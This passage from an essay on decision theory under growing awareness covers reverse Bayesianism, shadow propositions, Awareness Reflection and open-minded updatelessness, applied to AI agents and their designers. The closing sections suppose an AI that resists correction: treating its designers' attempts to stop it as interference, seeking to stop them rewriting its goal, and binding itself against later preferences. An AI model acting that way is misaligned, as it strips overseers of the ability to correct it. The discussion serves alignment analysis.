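Dust, graphite and gem keep their old ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and the rule also determines the credence in the new category. Schipper shows that the ratio rule doesn't follow from treating similar patterns as equally likely, but does hold in this two-parameter model and in two simpler versions of it. De Morgan published one of those simpler versions in 1838, and it is probably the oldest explicit rule for predicting novelty.

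This handles expansion about as well as one could hope, provided that the draws are alike. A furnace that makes the same things year after year might meet that condition, but an AI whose abilities and surroundings keep changing would not. The model also can't account for the discovery of isotopes, because draws once counted as the same kind must stay that way, so the agent could never discover that two of its earlier diamonds were different. And the rule predicts how often surprises will come but doesn't help the agent decide what they are worth.

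### Placeholders for missing concepts

A single catch-all can't represent an agent that has some idea of what it is missing. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) give the agent "shadow propositions", which stand in for propositions it can't articulate. The agent may consider some worlds in which it understands everything and others with one or more shadow propositions, each true or false. When it hears of a new concept, it matches the concept to a shadow proposition. If it is unsure which match is right, it divides its credence among the possible matches. It also rules out any world that had too few shadow propositions to accommodate the discovery.

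Ruling out those worlds can change the agent's opinions about things it already understood. Halpern and Piermont describe someone who watches a woman act strangely and concludes that she is irrational. When he becomes aware of a fact he had never considered, he realises that he didn't fully understand the situation, and he now thinks it more likely that she had a good reason.

An AI could go through something similar with its designers. Suppose the diamond agent sees them throw away a batch of perfect diamonds. Its credence that it knows every property of diamonds that matters is 0.8. It thinks the designers are 90 per cent likely to be making a mistake if it does know them all, and 30 per cent likely if it doesn't. Its overall credence in a mistake is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Then it learns that diamonds can contain carbon-14, though not whether these ones did. This rules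 out the possibility that it already knew every property that mattered, so its credence in a mistake falls to 0.3.

That change rightly breaks the ratio rule, because the mere existence of a concept the agent lacked is evidence that its designers know things it doesn't. In Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, the evidence was the content of the new concept.

Halpern and Piermont's model is about belief, but shadow propositions could also let designers supply values for concepts they haven't heard of. Suppose the agent had one placeholder for an unknown property that makes diamonds dangerous, worth −90, and another for an unknown property that collectors prize, worth 30. If it later learns of carbon-14 and thinks this is 70 per cent likely to be the dangerous property and 30 per cent likely to be the prized one, it should value diamonds that contain carbon-14 at 0.7 × (−90) + 0.3 × 30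 = −54.

The agent might choose the wrong match. Halpern and Piermont discuss restaurants that receive hygiene grades from A to F. A diner who has never heard of the system and sees a B in the window may assume that the only grades are pass and fail, and that a B is a fail. The restaurant might therefore do better to hide its B, even though the grade is above average. Anyone who introduces a concept to an AI also risks having the AI misinterpret it.

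### Should an agent trust its more aware self?

An agent can sometimes predict how its opinions will change even though it can't predict which concept will change them. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for this case, which they call Awareness Reflection. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the agent's awareness grows, that nothing else disturbs its thinking, and that it ends up with credences Pᵢ⁺. Then for every proposition A that it can already consider,

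P(A | Gᵢ) = Pᵢ⁺(A).

If the agent is certain that exactly one of G₁, G₂ and so on is true, its present credence must be the average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely it thinks each of them is:

P(A) = P(G₁)P₁⁺(A) + P(G₂)P₂⁺(A) + …

The informal argument is that the later self is just like the present one but more aware, so the present self has no reason to disagree with it. If an agent expects to become more confident of rain once it has thought of more kinds of weather, it should be more confident of rain already.

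Steele and Stefánsson also adapt a betting argument that Bas van Fraassen gave for a similar principle about ordinary learning. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in G, the proposition that its awareness will grow and leave it with a credence of 0.4 in diamond. Its present credence in diamond given G is 0.6, but the principle requires 0.4. A bookmaker sells the agent three bets at prices it considers fair. If G comes true, he pays the agent 40p for a fourth bet, which pays him £1 if the run yields diamond.

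| | G is false | G is true, diamond | G is true, no diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, bought for 30p: pays £1 if G is true and the run yields diamond | −30p | +70p | −30p |
| Bet 2, bought for 30p: pays 60p if G is false | +30p | −30p | −30p |
| Bet 3, bought for 10p: pays 20p if G is true | −10p | +10p | +10p |
| Bet 4, sold for 40p if G is true: costs £1 if the run yields diamond | – | −60p | +40p |
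| Total | −10p | −10p | −10p |

The argument assumes that the agent takes every bet it considers fair and that a guaranteed loss is a sign of irrationality. It also requires the agent to have definite credences about its own future credences. An agent that can't say what it will become aware of may seem unable to meet this requirement. Steele and Stefánsson reply that it only has to predict how awareness growth will affect its credences in propositions it already understands. They concede that the principle may still rarely apply, because the agent must also be sure that nothing but awareness growth will affect its judgement. A mind-altering drug would violate this condition, and so might any experience that upset the agent's whole system of beliefs.

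#### The conflict with reverse Bayesianism

An agent can obey Awareness Reflection while being certain it will break the ratio rule. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach has credence 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. She expects that once she has thought of it, she will have either 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in cloud, or the reverse. She considers these equally likely, so her expected credence in each is still 0.4. But she knows the ratio of her credence in sun to her credence in cloud will change from 1:1 to either 3:1 or 1:3.

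An agent with a catch-all anticipates only refinements, so if it plans to obey the ratio rule, it expects its old credences to stay the same and therefore satisfies Awareness Reflection. The bets above are an argument against violating Awareness Reflection, but not against violating the ratio rule. Steele and Stefánsson take this as another reason to doubt the ratio rule. I think a designer should too, because a system makes no mistake by expecting its odds to shift when it doesn't know which way.

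### When preferences may change too

Preference Awareness Reflection extends the idea to choices. If an agent predicts that it will gain awareness and change in no other way, it shouldn't expect to rank two acts differently from how it ranks them now. This expectation is based on the average of the values it might later assign to each act. Suppose someone values the beach at 6 and staying at home at 5, and thinks she is equally likely to value the beach at 10 or 2 once she has thought of mist. Her ranking may well reverse, but her expected value for the beach is still 6.

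An agent that violates the principle will give something up to restrict its own later choices. If it prefers the beach now but expects to prefer staying at home once it knows more, it should be willing to give something up to make staying at home impossible, even though it would then be acting on less information. Steele and Stefánsson accept that such restrictions can be sensible in other cases. A father who vividly remembers his sleepless nights might have a vasectomy so that he can't give in to a later wish for another child. His case differs from the agent's because he may have a better idea now of what small children are like than he will have later.

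Their book takes an agent's basic ends as given and examines how to pursue them, setting aside the possibility that new concepts will change those ends. Their 2022 paper goes further, in response to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that nobody can rationally choose to become a parent on the basis of what it will be like. People learn this only by having a child, which may also change what they care about.

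Steele and Stefánsson agree that the change is radical, but treat it as awareness growth that one can anticipate. Someone considering parenthood should ask how she would value the outcome if she had been through it. She can look at similar people who have had children and at how earlier radically new experiences turned out for her. Formally, supposing that her more aware self would value an outcome at v, she should value it at v. If she thinks she is 70 per cent likely to value it at 5 and 30 per cent likely to value it at −20, she should value it now at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−20) = −2.5. This average also assumes that her credences about events will stay the same and that she doesn't mind which values she ends up with.

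She need not defer to every future self. If parenthood, or a drug, might turn her into someone whose judgement she has no reason to respect, she can leave that person out and average over the selves she considers more enlightened. This can change the average a lot. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance of becoming someone she doesn't respect, who would value the outcome at 100, and the other two possibilities split the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. The average is 48.75 if she includes that self and −2.5, as before, if she leaves it out.

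So the advice depends on telling enlightenment from corruption. Steele and Stefánsson admit that an agent can't do this by looking at how much its credences change, because they think even large changes can be rational. They suggest checking whether something interfered with the agent's thinking. This test is workable for drugs but much harder to apply to an AI after another round of training, which may improve its concepts and alter its goals in the same step.

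### Revising a commitment

Should an AI defer to its later, more aware preferences or bind itself to its present ones? The closest published discussion is about plans rather than values. *Open-minded updatelessness* starts with "updateless" agents, which follow whichever plan looked best at the outset, even after observations that make them wish they could abandon it. When a closed-minded agent becomes aware of something new, it keeps its plan, whereas an open-minded one makes a new plan using the credences it should have had at the outset, as the post advises Alice to do in the game of Chicken.

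Suppose Alice gets 1 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. If she always goes straight, a sane driver predicts this and swerves, while a crazy one crashes into her. If she plans to swerve whenever he goes straight, both kinds of driver go straight and she gets −1. Once she decides that she should have assigned a probability of 0.3 to the other driver being crazy, the expected payoff of always going straight is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. This is worse than −1, so she should swerve. With these payoffs, swerving is better whenever that probability is above 2/11, or about 0.18.

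A sane driver exploits her willingness to swerve, which loses her 2 points. *Open-minded updatelessness* also defines an agent that revises its plan only when doing so wouldn't make it exploitable. That agent would keep going and accept a score of −2.3 by its own revised estimate. The post favours the exploitable agent.

One commenter argued that none of this is necessary because Alice should give some credence to irrational opponents from the start and choose the commitment with the highest expected value. He added that if she can revoke the commitment, she loses the advantage of having made it. The reply was that Alice should indeed have a catch-all, which might prevent some bad commitments. But when the catch-all turns into a specific hypothesis, she still has to decide whether to judge her plan by her old credences or by better-informed ones.

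The commenter who expected agents to compete over one another's awareness also asked why this was any better than giving in to threats. The reply was that other agents can gain only by making Alice aware of things she would have wanted to know at the outset. But a manipulator can choose which of those things to mention, which weakens the reply. A third reader doubted that anyone yet knows how to set the credences an agent "should have had", and the proposal depends on them.

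A closed-minded agent may also be unable to keep its values unchanged. The post points out that a committed agent may discover that its planned action is impossible, and then its plan gives it no guidance. Similarly, an AI that bound itself to a goal about absolute simultaneity would have to reinterpret that goal as soon as it adopted relativity.

### Whose later preferences?

If an agent's present values only roughly capture what its designers want, it has reason to be wary of both options. Binding itself to those values would lock in their omissions. The furnace agent that committed to making diamonds before it had the concept of carbon monoxide would go on poisoning the workshop, and might treat its designers' attempts to stop it as interference with the plan.

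It is no safer for the agent to defer to its own later preferences. Awareness growth leaves most new values undetermined, and the agent will later approve of whatever values it fills in. Deference can even cause damage before the agent's awareness grows. Suppose the agent predicts that it will come to value the contents of its catch-all, "something else", at 1,000, and it regards this change as enlightenment. It should then value "something else" at 1,000 now, so it will start choosing furnaces for their chance of producing something nobody has seen before.

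It would be better for the agent to defer to what its *designers* would want if they had the new concepts. Suppose they have told it that a batch of diamond is worth 10, and it has a credence of 0.2 that they will discover something that makes them value the batch at −90. It can't ask them which value is right, because they don't have the concept either. If it makes the batch now and can't undo it, the expected value to them is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10. If waiting for the discovery loses 1 unit of value, and the agent then makes the batch only if they still want it, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. An agent that kept the value fixed at 10 would see no reason to wait.

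As with the pictures of faces, this works only if the agent cares what its designers want. An agent that values diamond for its own sake is more like the father considering a vasectomy. It may foresee that its designers will learn about carbon-14 and rewrite its goal, which would give it a motive to stop them. *Open-minded updatelessness* lists reasons an open-minded agent might make itself closed-minded, including that it expects to have preferences it doesn't currently endorse. Preference Awareness Reflection wouldn't count against that decision, because it applies only to changes in awareness alone, and the agent would see having its goal rewritten as a different kind of change.
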